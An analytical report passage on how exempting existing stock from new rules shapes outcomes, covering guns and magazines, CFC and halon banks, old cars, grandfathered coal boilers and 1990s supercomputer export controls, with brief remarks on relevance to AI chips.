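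That calculation assumes that criminals keep buying recent guns after the rule changes. They may do so if the new guns suit them as well as the old ones. If the rule removes something they want, they can turn to older guns, and the exempt stock then matters more than its share of past crimes suggests. Both patterns may have appeared after 1994. The use of assault weapons fell fairly quickly, as would happen if offenders had relied on recently sold guns and could use something else when sales stopped. Large magazines had no legal replacement with the same capacity, so offenders may have turned to the exempt ones, which were cheap and plentiful.

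In a 2004 survey of state prisoners who had carried a gun during their crime, about 10% had bought it from a licensed shop or pawnbroker, and about 70% had got it from friends, family or street sources. Guns used in crime have therefore usually changed hands at least once after their first sale, and a rule could apply to exempt guns at those transfers.

Trace data record a gun's first retail sale and its recovery but none of these later transfers, so a gun with a ten-year time-to-crime might have spent nine of those years in a drawer or passed through six owners. The data cover only guns that police recover and choose to trace, and tracing works poorly for very old guns and for home-made ones without serial numbers, so the average time-to-crime can leave out some old guns. They do not cover magazines. Krouse (2004) noted in *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*, a briefing for Congress, that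 opponents of the 1994 law disputed the data and that researchers were still debating how to use them. Federal law limits who can see the records.

A buying boom alone can also make time-to-crime fall. In 2020 police recovered almost twice as many guns within a year of purchase as in 2019, according to The Trace. Production and imports rose 62% that year, so there were many more new guns to recover. The boom accounts for a good part of the increase, though probably not all of it.

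### What machine-gun prices show

Machine guns, which keep firing as long as the user holds down the trigger, come closest to a perfectly closed exempt stock. Americans have needed federal approval to own one since 1934, and a 1986 law stopped civilians from registering new ones. Owners can still sell those registered earlier, called transferable machine guns, with federal approval for each sale. Imports cannot refill this stock the way they refilled the stock of magazines.

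Dealers commonly ask tens of thousands of dollars for a transferable machine gun, many times the price of a semi-automatic rifle of similar design. Nobody publishes an official series of these prices, so they are only rough evidence. Most of the gap comes from scarcity, since the two guns cost about the same to make. But a buyer would not pay so much for something about to wear out. Suppose that owning a gun is worth a constant amount v each year, that the buyer could earn a return r on the money elsewhere, and that the gun has a chance d of being lost or ruined each year. The most the buyer should pay is

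P = v / (r + d)

With an annual return of 5% and annual attrition of 1%, the gun is worth almost 17 times the value of a year's use. At 20% attrition, it is worth only four times that value. The price therefore reflects buyers' expectation that the gun will last and that Congress will not end the exemption.

A high price could reflect either durability or scarcity, because a small d and a large v both raise it. Comparing the price with the item's rent would help separate them, since rent depends on v and the ratio of price to rent depends mostly on r and d. For machine guns, the law also makes d very small. The registration attaches to one numbered part of the gun, usually the frame, so an owner can replace the barrel, bolt and springs as they wear out and still have the same exempt machine gun. The high price makes such repairs worthwhile.

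A high price also keeps exempt machine guns away from most criminals, who have found a cheaper way to get the same rate of fire. Vital City describes "Glock switches", small devices that make a semi-automatic pistol automatic. These pistols come from an unrestricted stock that numbers in the tens of millions and is still growing.

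## Refrigerators, chillers and the CFCs inside them

The 1994 assault weapons ban left ammunition on sale, so owners of exempt rifles could keep firing them. Many cooling machines also need resupply, because they leak refrigerant, the fluid that carries heat out of them. For much of the twentieth century, the refrigerant was often a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), one of a family of stable gases that manufacturers also used to propel sprays and fill the bubbles in insulating foam. When CFCs reach the upper atmosphere, their chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty in force since 1989, developed countries ended nearly all CFC production first, and developing countries followed by 2010.

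The treaty restricts production and trade, but it let owners keep the machines and foam they already had, and it does not prohibit leaks of the gas inside them. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* calls these leaks a major gap in the treaty's strategy.

### How long the machines run

Household refrigerators last about 20 years on average, according to *Refrigeration* (2005), a chapter by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which advises the Protocol's members. Factories were then making more than 80 million a year, which implies about 1.6 billion in use at that lifespan.

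A car's air conditioner usually lasts about as long as the car, often 10 to 15 years. A chiller, the large machine that cools water for air conditioning in an office block or hospital, commonly runs for 20 to 30 years. Foam in a wall or roof stays there until someone renovates or demolishes the building, which may take 50 years or more. The same exemption can therefore be nearly over for cars but last decades longer for buildings.

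### How long the gas lasts

Scientists call the CFCs still inside equipment and foam the bank. Gas can leak from the bank years before a machine stops working, or escape years afterwards from the foam of a refrigerator in a landfill. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) starts from an industry-based estimate that insulating foam loses about 3.66% of its gas each year. *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2022) gives a loss of 10–20% a year for refillable cooling equipment, while sprays release everything within two years.

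Once in the air, the gas lasts until it drifts high enough for sunlight to break it apart. The usual recommended lifetimes are 52 years for CFC-11, most of which is now in foam, and 102 years for CFC-12, the main CFC in cooling equipment. Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) estimated 49 and 85 years in *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*. These are all mean lives, like 1/d in the attrition formula, so half of the gas is gone before then.

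| Where the gas is | Lost each year | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Refillable cooling equipment | 10–20% | 3.5–7 years |
| Insulating foam | 3.66% | 19 years |
| Air, CFC-11 | 1.9% | 36 years |
| Air, CFC-12 | 1.0% | 71 years |

CFC-11 used in foam lasts for the time it stays in the foam plus the time it then stays in the air. Suppose a factory sealed 100 kilograms of it into foam in 1990. At these rates, about 27 kilograms are still in the foam in 2026 and 49 are in the air, so only 24 have broken down. In 2050, 11 kilograms will still be in the foam and 43 in the air.

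### Estimating the bank

CFCs are easier to check than guns, because the gas that escapes mixes through the whole atmosphere, where stations have measured it since about 1980, while gun counts depend on what owners tell researchers. Suppose the air holds 100 units of CFC-11, of which 98 should survive until next year. If the stations then find 99, one unit must have entered the air during the year.

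One way to estimate the bank is to add up everything that factories reported making and subtract everything that has escaped. The result is sensitive to small errors because it is the difference between two large numbers. If CFC-11 lasts 45 years in the air, much of it must have broken down already, so emissions must have been high enough to empty the bank by 2010. If it lasts about 63 years, the bank still held close to a million tonnes that year. Small errors in reported production matter almost as much, since raising it by 5% makes the estimated bank in 2011 about 50% larger.

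The alternative is to list how much equipment of each type manufacturers sold and how fast each type leaks. Lickley and colleagues combined the two methods in 2020. Their model updates the bank one year at a time:

bank this year = (1 − r) × bank last year + (1 − e) × production this year

Each year's emissions are r times the previous year's bank plus e times that year's production, where r is the share of the bank that leaks in a year and e is the share of new production that escapes at once. Once production stops, all emissions come from the bank. The team drew a million combinations of production and leak rates from plausible ranges, calculated the emissions each would have caused, and gave more weight to the combinations that best matched the emissions inferred from air measurements.

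They concluded that the banks were larger than the main international assessments had assumed. Factories had probably made about 13% more CFC-11 than they reported, and a substantial bank of CFC-12 still existed, although the 2018 assessment had judged it exhausted. These results come partly from the assumed ranges, which allowed true production to be far above the reported figure but no more than 5% below it. This is reasonable, since a country is more likely to overlook a factory than to report one that doesn't exist, but it raises the estimate of the bank.

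The team also projected emissions up to 2100, assuming that nobody was making CFCs illegally.

| | Emissions 2000–2020 | Emissions 2020–2100 if nobody removes the bank |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1.25 million tonnes | 1.32 million tonnes |
| CFC-12 | 1.86 million tonnes | 0.29 million tonnes |

By 2020, about 86% of the century's expected CFC-12 emissions had happened, compared with only about half of the CFC-11 emissions. Both gases had the same final deadline under the same treaty. The difference comes mostly from the equipment, since cooling machines leak much faster than foam.

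If the banks leak undisturbed, ozone-destroying chlorine over Antarctica returns to its 1980 level in 2080. Destroying all of them in 2020 would have brought the date forward to 2074, and destroying them in 2000 would have brought it forward to 2067. CFCs also warm the climate. The emissions expected after 2020 are equivalent to about nine billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 25 billion for 2000 to 2020, so most of the benefit of removing the exempt stock had already been lost by 2020. Destroying all of the banks was never realistic, because although technicians can pump gas out of a chiller, foam is spread through millions of walls, and tearing out foam that still insulates a building could waste more energy than it saves.

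In their 2022 study, Lickley and colleagues tested a model in which all CFC-12 equipment of a given type retired at the same age. The model produced a dip in emissions that the air measurements did not show, so they concluded that owners dismantle equipment over a range of ages. This supports an assumption between the constant attrition rate and the sharply clustered lifespans of the simple models.

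### Telling old leaks from new production

Legal leaks from the bank make the production ban harder to enforce. A laboratory that detects CFC-11 in the air can't tell whether the gas came from a refrigerator made in 1985 or from an illegal factory. It has to subtract an estimate of the bank's leaks from total emissions to estimate how much came from new production.

In 2018 researchers reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Lickley and colleagues found in 2021 that the rise understated the problem, because leaks from the bank should have been falling. They estimated that total CFC-11 emissions were about 78,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, of which 54,000 came from the bank and about 23,000 (plausible range 14,000 to 36,000) from other sources. Another team had traced a rise of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China,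 so other places probably contributed too. For CFC-12 the unexplained amount was about 18,000 tonnes a year, but the range included zero.

Illegal production can also add to the exempt stock, much as imports replenished the stock of large magazines after 1994. Most of the new CFC-11 probably went into foam, where it is hard to distinguish from old gas. The 2020 study estimated that unreported production had added about 140,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 bank.

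### Controlling a machine through its refills

The Protocol did not order anyone to scrap a working chiller. But it stopped the production of the gas that leaking chillers need, and that can end a machine's use of CFCs long before the machine wears out. The yearly demand for refills is

servicing demand = N × c × l

where N is the number of machines still in use, c is the charge (the amount of gas a full machine holds), and l is the share of the charge that leaks each year. Take 1,000 chillers that each hold 500 kilograms and leak 10% a year. Together they need 50 tonnes of gas a year. If 4% of the chillers retire each year, demand falls slowly, and the fleet needs 1,250 tonnes over its remaining life, or two and a half times what the machines held at the start.

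Suppose a government now ends the supply of new gas and nobody has a stockpile. The only source left is retired chillers. In the first year 40 machines retire with 20 tonnes inside them, and if technicians recover 80% of it, they get 16 tonnes, which is well short of 50. To keep the others full, owners would have to retire machines at a rate of

d = l / s

where s is the share of gas that technicians recover. That gives 12.5% a year, and the stock half-life falls from 17 years to 5.5. The leak rate now determines how long the fleet lasts, and the durability of the compressors hardly matters.

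Owners can avoid retiring chillers early by repairing leaks. If leaks fall to 3% a year, the fleet needs 15 tonnes of gas a year and chillers retired on the usual schedule supply 16, so the ban on new gas no longer shortens the use of old chillers. The ban rarely shortens the use of household refrigerators either, because their cooling circuits are sealed and most never need a refill. Controlling a consumable therefore limits the use of leaky equipment quickly but has little effect on well-sealed equipment.

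Owners respond to the price of refrigerant before supplies run out. Suppose converting a chiller to another refrigerant costs the equivalent of $6,000 a year over its remaining life. A chiller that needs 50 kilograms a year costs $500 a year to refill when refrigerant is $10 a kilogram, so the owner keeps refilling it. Conversion becomes cheaper once the price passes $120 a kilogram. An owner who first cuts leaks to 3% needs only 15 kilograms a year and can keep refilling until the price reaches $400 a kilogram.

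Once a machine is converted to another refrigerant, its lifespan no longer affects how long the exemption matters. A converted chiller may run for another fifteen years without CFCs. Many American drivers likewise had mechanics adapt their older cars' air conditioners to a refrigerant without chlorine. If conversion is impossible or costs too much, the high price of CFCs makes the machine uneconomic to run, and the owner replaces it.

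Supply cuts are rarely as complete as in the example. Treaty rules often allow some supply for servicing. For some of the gases that replaced CFCs, the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, lists an annual average allowance of 2.5%. Smugglers have sold new CFCs relabelled as recycled. The method also requires an input that the owner can't make or easily replace, and this would need checking for AI chips, which depend on power, parts and software.

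### Halon in aircraft

Halons are chemical relatives of CFCs that contain bromine, which destroys ozone more effectively than chlorine. They put out fires without soaking or corroding what they protect. Halons make up a small part of the world's banked gases by mass, but Lickley and colleagues estimated that they account for 46% of the bank's potential to destroy ozone, the same share as CFC-11 and CFC-12 together.

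Aircraft engines and cargo compartments still depend on halon 1301 for fire protection, according to TEAP's *May 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Developed countries stopped making it for firefighting in 1994 and the rest of the world stopped in 2010, according to Jensen Hughes, a fire-safety consultancy. Airlines have since refilled their systems with recycled gas. An industry paper for ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, describes this reliance on existing stocks as a permitted essential use.

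The panel's three earlier estimates divide the bank into gas available for refills and gas locked into systems in long-term use. Subtracting the available gas from the total gives the second column.

| Year of estimate | Locked into systems | Available for refills | Date available gas runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 26,500 tonnes | 15,500 tonnes | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 25,250 tonnes | 12,500 tonnes | 2032–2054 |
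| 2022 | 26,690 tonnes | 7,620 tonnes | 2030–2049 |

The available gas halved in seven years while the installed amount hardly changed, because refills after leaks and discharges come from the available stock. TEAP thinks this explains why each new forecast brings the run-out date forward. It does explain why the available stock shrinks so fast, but forecasts that counted the refills properly would not keep bringing the date forward. The earlier estimates probably also assumed too little leakage or too much usable gas.

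In 2026 the panel moved the date to 2035, give or take four years. To estimate this, it assumed leak rates for the other uses, such as 1–2% a year in oil and gas, and calculated that aviation must be losing 10–15% a year to account for the halon in the atmosphere. If aircraft fly for about 25 years, roughly 4% retire each year, so even recovering all the halon from scrapped aircraft could not replace what the rest lose.

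That calculation depends on an uncertain assumption about how much halon 1301 escapes from chemical plants, which still make it as a raw material for other products. TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026), a set of slides for a July meeting in Bangkok, assumes that 26% of this production escapes. If the plants lose less, more of the halon in the air must come from the bank, and the bank will run out sooner.

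Unlike the old chillers, this exempt stock is growing. ICAO's Assembly asked for halon-free cargo compartments only in new aircraft types submitted for certification after a date around 2024, and it has since called for a revised date. New aircraft built to existing designs may therefore still carry halon. The July slides project that designs now in production will need halon for at least 50 years, decades longer than the supply is likely to last. They also warn that being unable to refill a fire-suppression system after a leak or discharge "undermines the system's viability".

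Substitutes for use in cargo compartments are close but face obstacles. American regulators have accepted a blend of carbon dioxide and another chemical for use in aircraft. But that second chemical belongs to a large family of persistent fluorinated compounds that the European Union may restrict, and a draft opinion from one of the EU's expert committees offers no exemption for cargo compartments. TEAP knows of no other new agent under active development, and expects that any that emerged would take at least ten years to reach full commercial use.

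Governments could also allow factories to make new halon for aircraft, but a country would first have to show that recycled halon is not available in sufficient quantity and quality. No application met that test in 1993 or 1994, and TEAP believes none would in the near term.

For now, the treaty's members are trying to make better use of the existing gas. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/4* lists several reasons supply is uncertain, including the difficulty of shipping recycled halon across borders and companies destroying halon for carbon credits. It encourages countries to reconsider their import and export restrictions so that recovered halon can reach those who still need it.

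## Old cars and power plants exempted from emission standards

A shortage of refrigerant can force owners to retire an exempt chiller early. But an exemption can also keep old items in use longer than they would have been without the rule, because the rule can make new ones more expensive. Economists have studied this effect most closely in American cars and coal-fired power plants.

### The decision to scrap a car

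Most old cars leave the road when a crash or breakdown presents someone with a repair bill. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, a review of rules that set stricter standards for newer items, gives the condition for scrapping. In simplified form, an owner scraps the car if

P − S < R

where P is the price of the car in working order, S is what a scrapyard pays for it as it stands, and R is the repair bill.

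Suppose a 15-year-old car would sell for $2,700 in working order and a scrapyard pays $300. Any repair that costs less than $2,400 is worth making. If the gearbox fails and a garage asks $2,500 to replace it, the owner scraps the car.

Suppose a new emission standard makes new cars more expensive. Some people buy used cars instead of new ones, and used-car prices rise by 10%. The same car would now sell for $2,970, so repairs are worthwhile up to $2,670, and someone pays for the gearbox. This could be the present owner, or a mechanic or towing company that takes the car, repairs it and sells it. The car's service life is longer, although its physical life hasn't changed.

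### Gruenspecht's estimate

In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht argued that a stricter standard for new cars could increase pollution for a time, because some people would put off buying a new car and keep their old one. Pollution rises if the old cars kept on the road add more emissions than the cleaner new cars save. Economists now call the longer life of exempt items the Gruenspecht effect.

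Gruenspecht tested the argument on the 1981 American standards for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. He used past data to estimate how strongly buyers and owners respond to car prices, and combined this with a separate estimate of how much the standards added to the cost of a new car. According to Stavins, he found that the standards cut new-car sales by 2–5% over the first five years. Compared with what would have happened without the standards, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher, while nitrogen oxides were lower throughout. After six years all three were lower, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was down 4.5% and hydrocarbons 15%. Gruenspecht published a year after the standards began, so most of these figures are projections.

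He also considered paying owners $250 for each 15-year-old car they scrapped. In the example above, this would raise S from $300 to $550 and lower the repair limit from $2,670 to $2,420, so the owner would scrap the car with the broken gearbox after all. He found that adding such a payment to the standards would leave the air cleaner than the standards alone.

In 2001 Gruenspecht applied the same reasoning to a California rule that would have required carmakers to sell some electric cars. Carmakers would have spread the cost over all their models, and he estimated that new-car purchases would fall by 2–3%. The old cars that people kept would have added more pollution than the electric cars prevented.

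### How strongly scrapping responds to price

Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, measured how scrapping responds to used-car prices across the whole American fleet. They combined registration counts for each model from 1999 to 2009 with used-car prices from a dealers' association. They counted each year's fall in registrations as scrapping, which includes exported cars, about 5% of the total. Owners scrapped 1.6% of two-year-old cars in a year, 4% of ten-year-old cars and 14.5% of nineteen-year-old cars. At these rates, half of ten-year-old cars leave the road in a little over seven years.

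Comparing used-car prices with scrap rates would understate how much higher prices reduce scrapping. If mechanics' wages rise, owners scrap more cars, and the resulting shortage raises the price of the rest, so high prices can go together with more scrapping. Jacobsen and van Benthem instead used price changes caused by the cost of gasoline, which affects what buyers will pay for a car but not the cost of repairing it. When gasoline becomes more expensive, buyers pay more for economical cars and less for inefficient ones. A rise of $1 a gallon increased the price of the most economical quarter of used cars by $1,401 relative to the least economical quarter. Owners then scrapped fewer of the economical cars and more of the inefficient ones.

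From this the two economists calculated a scrap elasticity, the percentage change in the scrap rate when a car's value rises by 1%. It was about −0.7, so a 10% rise in value cuts the scrap rate by about 7%. For cars aged ten to nineteen it was about −0.6. If a rule raised used-car prices by 10% and kept them there, 406 of every 1,000 ten-year-old cars would still be on the road nine years later, instead of 384.

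They then simulated tighter American fuel-economy standards. The old standards required new cars to average 35 miles per gallon in 2020, and the new ones required 41.7 in 2020 and 54.5 in 2025. In the simulation, new-car prices rose $505 a year faster than under the old standards, and used-car prices rose $103 a year faster. Large used cars with poor fuel economy gained the most value because carmakers sold fewer new ones. Used cars stayed on the road longer, which cancelled 12.5% of the fuel savings by 2025. The figure was 14–16% when they simulated a uniform increase of one mile per gallon instead.

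| Change to the simulation | Share of fuel savings lost by 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Scrap elasticity of −0.5 | 10.2% |
| Scrap elasticity of −1.0 | 17.1% |
| Buyers 50% less willing to switch between newer and older cars | 6.6% |
| Buyers 50% more willing to switch | 15.9% |
| Gasoline at $3.00 a gallon instead of $1.83 | 21.4% |

The true loss may be smaller. In *Vehicle Lifetime Trends and Scrappage Behavior in the U.S. Used Car Market*, Bento, Roth and Zuo used national counts of cars from 1969 to 2014 to estimate an elasticity of only −0.4, which would probably put the simulated loss below 10%. They also found that the average life of a car rose from 12.2 years in the 1970s to 15.6 in the 2000s. The Gruenspecht effect can't explain all of that increase, because manufacturers also built better cars.

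The pollution from an extra old car depends on how far people drive it and how much it emits per mile. In the survey data that Jacobsen and van Benthem used, an 18-year-old car covered about 6,300 miles a year, half as many as a new one. But new vehicles' emissions per mile have fallen by more than 99% since the 1960s, according to *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2023), so a car from that decade could pollute as much per mile as a hundred new ones. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Are Vehicle Air Pollution Standards Effective, Efficient, and Equitable* concludes that the pollution from older vehicles often costs society more than the vehicles are worth.

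### Coal plants under the Clean Air Act

Most cars are gone within twenty years, which limits how long the Gruenspecht effect can last, but power plants run for much longer. The Clean Air Act of 1970, the main American law on air pollution, limited sulphur dioxide from new coal boilers at power plants. Amendments in 1977 added New Source Review, a permit process that in effect required large new boilers to have scrubbers to remove sulphur dioxide from their exhaust. Existing boilers were exempt from these federal requirements until their owners made a major modification that increased emissions, though many still had to meet state limits.

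*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites government estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to operate. A scrubber also raises the boiler's fuel use by about 2%.

These costs can delay replacement by years. Suppose a new 100-megawatt plant without a scrubber would cost $28 million a year, counting construction spread over its life. The old plant's costs rise by $0.5 million a year as it wears out, and the owner replaces it when they reach $28 million. Now the rule requires a $60 million scrubber on the new plant. Spread over 20 years without interest, that is $3 million a year, plus $1 million to operate it, so the new plant costs $32 million a year. The owner waits until the old plant costs that much too, which takes another eight years. In general,

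extra years of use = k / m

where k is the yearly cost that the rule adds to a new item and m is the yearly rise in the old item's cost. The more slowly an item wears out, the longer the same rule extends its life.

Congress did not expect the exemption to last long. At the time, people thought a coal plant had an ordinary economic life of about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 plants more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. Yet more than 40% of the boilers operating in 1977 were still running in 2018.

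That alone doesn't show that the exemption kept them open, since the 30-year estimate may have been too low. Two early studies in Stavins's review compared places and periods with stricter and looser regulation. Maloney and Brady (1988) found less investment in new plants where regulation was stricter, and concluded that the delay in retiring old ones had harmed the environment. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) estimated that regulation had raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. Both studies measured strictness by how much state air-quality agencies spent, which is a weak measure because a state may spend more on regulation when it has many old, dirty plants.

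In *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, the published version of the 2022 working paper, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) compared exempt boilers with those under New Source Review. According to the working paper, they adjusted for each boiler's age, size and location and for state pollution limits, which they had collected back to 1970. Exempt boilers are mostly older, so the result depends partly on how well the adjustment for age works. But the rules also depended on size and use. Large boilers that sold electricity came under New Source Review several years before industrial ones, so some boilers of similar age had different obligations.

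They found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. This implies that about 1.6% of boilers retire each year with the exemption and 4% without it. If those rates stayed constant, the half-life would be 43 years for exempt boilers and 17 years for the same boilers without an exemption. After 41 years, 52% would remain with the exemption and 19% without it. The actual share remaining in 2018 was over 40%, which is closer to the estimate with the exemption.

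Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 hours more each year than non-exempt ones, or 13% of the hours in a year. Stanton (1993) had found the same pattern. Scrubbers made new plants more expensive to run than many old ones, so utilities cut output from the new plants and kept the old ones at full capacity even when demand was low. A count of exempt boilers therefore understates their effect. People drive old cars less than new ones, so counting old cars overstates their effect.

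The harm from these exemptions is harder to estimate than how much they lengthen the lives of old plants. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the extra sulphur dioxide causes up to $2.5 billion of damage a year, while their earlier working paper estimated up to $65 billion. The working paper also found that exempt boilers had a smaller advantage in states with strict limits of their own, so regulators can weaken the effect of an exemption by applying another rule to the exempt stock.

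### Repairs that end the exemption

An old car keeps its exemption no matter how many repairs it gets, but a power plant could lose its exemption if its owner made a major modification. Routine maintenance did not count as a major modification, and owners and regulators disagreed about which projects were routine.

By the late 1980s some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so far that they were often or always out of service. According to documents from a court case that Bialek and colleagues describe, the company would normally have scrapped them. Instead, between 1988 and 2000, it replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit. Inflation may explain some of the difference, but few owners would spend so much on a failing plant if they could replace it cheaply.

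In 1999 the government began to sue utilities that it accused of passing off major upgrades as maintenance. The threat of losing an exemption could make owners retire old plants sooner, or keep them without improving them. Even an upgrade that let a plant burn less coal per unit of electricity was risky, because the plant would then run for more hours and might emit more in total.

A working paper by Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, tested whether the threat posed by the rule against major modifications reduced investment in exempt plants. It found some evidence that it did, but no discernible effect on how the plants operated.

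### Where the effect was small

An exemption can save owners a lot of money without keeping many plants open longer. Synapse's *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (1998), a study for American utility regulators, estimated that old coal plants avoided about $9 billion a year in pollution-control costs. Holding them to the standards for new plants would have cut their sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions by about 75%, but Synapse expected few to close. Most were apparently cheap enough to run that their owners would have paid for the equipment. This is hard to reconcile with a 60% cut in the retirement rate, although Synapse was forecasting closures, while Bialek-Gregory and colleagues were measuring retirements over many years. If Synapse was right, most of the extra pollution came from plants that would have stayed open without the exemption and polluted less.

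Results also differ between industries. Becker and Henderson (2000) found that exempting existing organic chemical plants kept some otherwise unprofitable ones in business. But Levinson (1999) found that exemptions had no significant effect on the age of commercial printing and paint manufacturing facilities.

Keeping exempted equipment in use longer doesn't always increase pollution. Nelson and colleagues found that regulation had made power plants older, but they mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions. Stavins suggests this is because newer plants may not have been much cleaner, since the fuel efficiency of new coal plants improved through the 1960s but stalled in the 1970s.

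### When an exemption lengthens life

Exempting old items from a rule substantially lengthens their lives only if the rule makes new ones much more expensive or less useful, and the same would be true of AI chips. In new coal plants, pollution controls accounted for roughly 20–27% of construction costs and 23–31% of annual generating costs. A rule that added 1% to either would give an owner little reason to keep an old plant. A rule can also raise the cost of cleaner alternatives. Swift (2000) estimated that New Source Review cost small gas turbines that supply both heat and power more than $25,000 per tonne of pollution removed, although they were already clean. That was 25 to 75 times the cost per tonne at existing sources.

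Owners must also be able to keep repairing the old items without costs rising too quickly. This is why Stavins expects the worst results from power plants and buildings, which wear out slowly. A crashed car is not worth fixing if the repairs cost more than the car would be worth, even at the higher price. A plant gains less from the rule if it loses its exemption when its owner rebuilds it.

Finally, the effect of an exemption depends on whether buyers who give up on new items turn to exempt ones or to something else. In Jacobsen and van Benthem's simulation, the share of fuel savings lost was half as large when buyers were less willing to switch between newer and older cars. After the 1994 assault weapons ban, gunmakers sold legal rifles without the banned features, so many buyers didn't need an exempt one. Gas-fired power plants can replace coal plants, and if gas is cheap enough, an owner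 may close an old coal plant even though it is still exempt.

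## Computers under export control in the 1990s

Utilities kept exempt coal boilers for decades partly because new ones cost so much, whereas computer owners had an incentive to replace their machines. In the late 1980s a supercomputer could cost tens of millions of dollars, but by 1995 a workstation, a powerful desktop computer for engineers, could match a single-processor Cray Y-MP, one of the leading supercomputers of those years. Throughout this period the United States and its allies were trying to keep fast computers away from potential adversaries, so their security rules covered machines that lost most of their value within a few years.

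### What the rules restricted

In 1949 Western governments set up CoCom, a committee that coordinated limits on exports to the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed the American government's approval. By then factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, too many for officials to track, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department began letting companies export some of them freely. The controls then concentrated on high-performance computers, which came mostly from the United States and Japan. The two countries had agreed in 1984 to regulate these exports together. Licensed buyers might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance, software that logged the machine's activity, or limits on who could use it.

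At first the two governments listed about ten machines by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The Mtops formula combines the theoretical speeds of a computer's processors and adjusts for the length of the numbers they handle. It ignores software and main memory size. When researchers moved a set of NASA test programs to workstations, slightly over half were too large to run on any of them.

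According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, the Clinton administration wanted to raise the 1991 threshold from 195 Mtops to 2,000, but its talks with Japan ended at 1,500. In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. The third had 50 members, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. Military buyers faced a lower limit, and the rules essentially prohibited sales to the fourth tier, countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism.

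The government revised the limits again in July 1999 and February 2000. GAO recorded that the president raised the limit for countries like Russia and China to 28,000 in August 2000. Five months later, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised it to 85,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported the next increase, to 190,000.

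| Date | Threshold (Mtops) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers under the agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers under the agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in the third tier |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Countries such as Russia and China |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The third tier |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Countries such as China, India and Russia |

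The thresholds rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every 13 months on average, though they did not all cover the same buyers.

### A floor, a ceiling and a list of jobs

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on computers make sense only if some important military work needs powerful computers, adversaries are capable of doing that work, and governments can keep the computers from them.

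They turned this into a range of possible thresholds. The floor is the performance of the most powerful machine that governments can't realistically keep from a determined buyer, or of the most powerful machine the buyer's country already has, whichever is higher. The ceiling is the performance of the most powerful machine available anywhere. A threshold below the floor burdens exporters without stopping anyone, and one above the ceiling covers no existing machine.

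To choose a point between the two, the team used data on some 700 computing applications at the Defense Department. They asked some of the people who ran them to name the least powerful computer that would do the job, then looked up its rating. Many found the question odd because they had spent their careers asking for faster machines, and the team thought some answers were rather subjective. With only about three months, the team could interview the staff of only a small fraction of the projects.

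The Stanford study put the floor at 4,000–5,000 Mtops in mid-1995, when the fastest machines exceeded 100,000. More than two-thirds of the applications with usable data needed less than the floor, so export controls could no longer keep them from anyone. Above the floor, one group of applications began at about 7,000 Mtops and another at about 10,000. The government could set the threshold close to the floor and control as much as possible, or set it just under the next group and free some sales with little harm to security. The limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers fits the second choice. GAO's *Export Controls*, which summarizes another 1998 report, describes the study as a key element in the decision.

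### Why the floor rose

Faster processors and manufacturers' decision to put more of them in each machine raised the floor for export controls. The performance of multiprocessor workstations grew about a hundredfold in the three years to 1995. Buyers could also enlarge these machines themselves. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor model for $128,000 and the full 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A buyer could import the small one legally and add processor boards later, creating a machine that would have needed a licence.

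Governments rely on manufacturers to track the machines they sell. Companies told the Stanford team that tracking became difficult at between 200 and several thousand machines. By mid-1995, customers had installed several thousand machines of one Silicon Graphics series alone. Many went through dealers, so no single company followed those machines from the factory to the user.

Rapid replacement made tracking harder still. One maker of high-end systems said that customers removed half of them within four years and that nearly all were out of service within eight to ten. At a constant attrition rate, a four-year half-life would leave 18% in use after ten years, so retirements must have been bunched more closely in time. The four-year figure measures only how long machines stayed at their first site. Where new models appeared every year or two, a large second-hand market developed within two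 or three years of a machine's launch, and the maker might not know who had bought the used machines. Rapid loss of value weakened the controls by putting used machines into circulation while they were still powerful.

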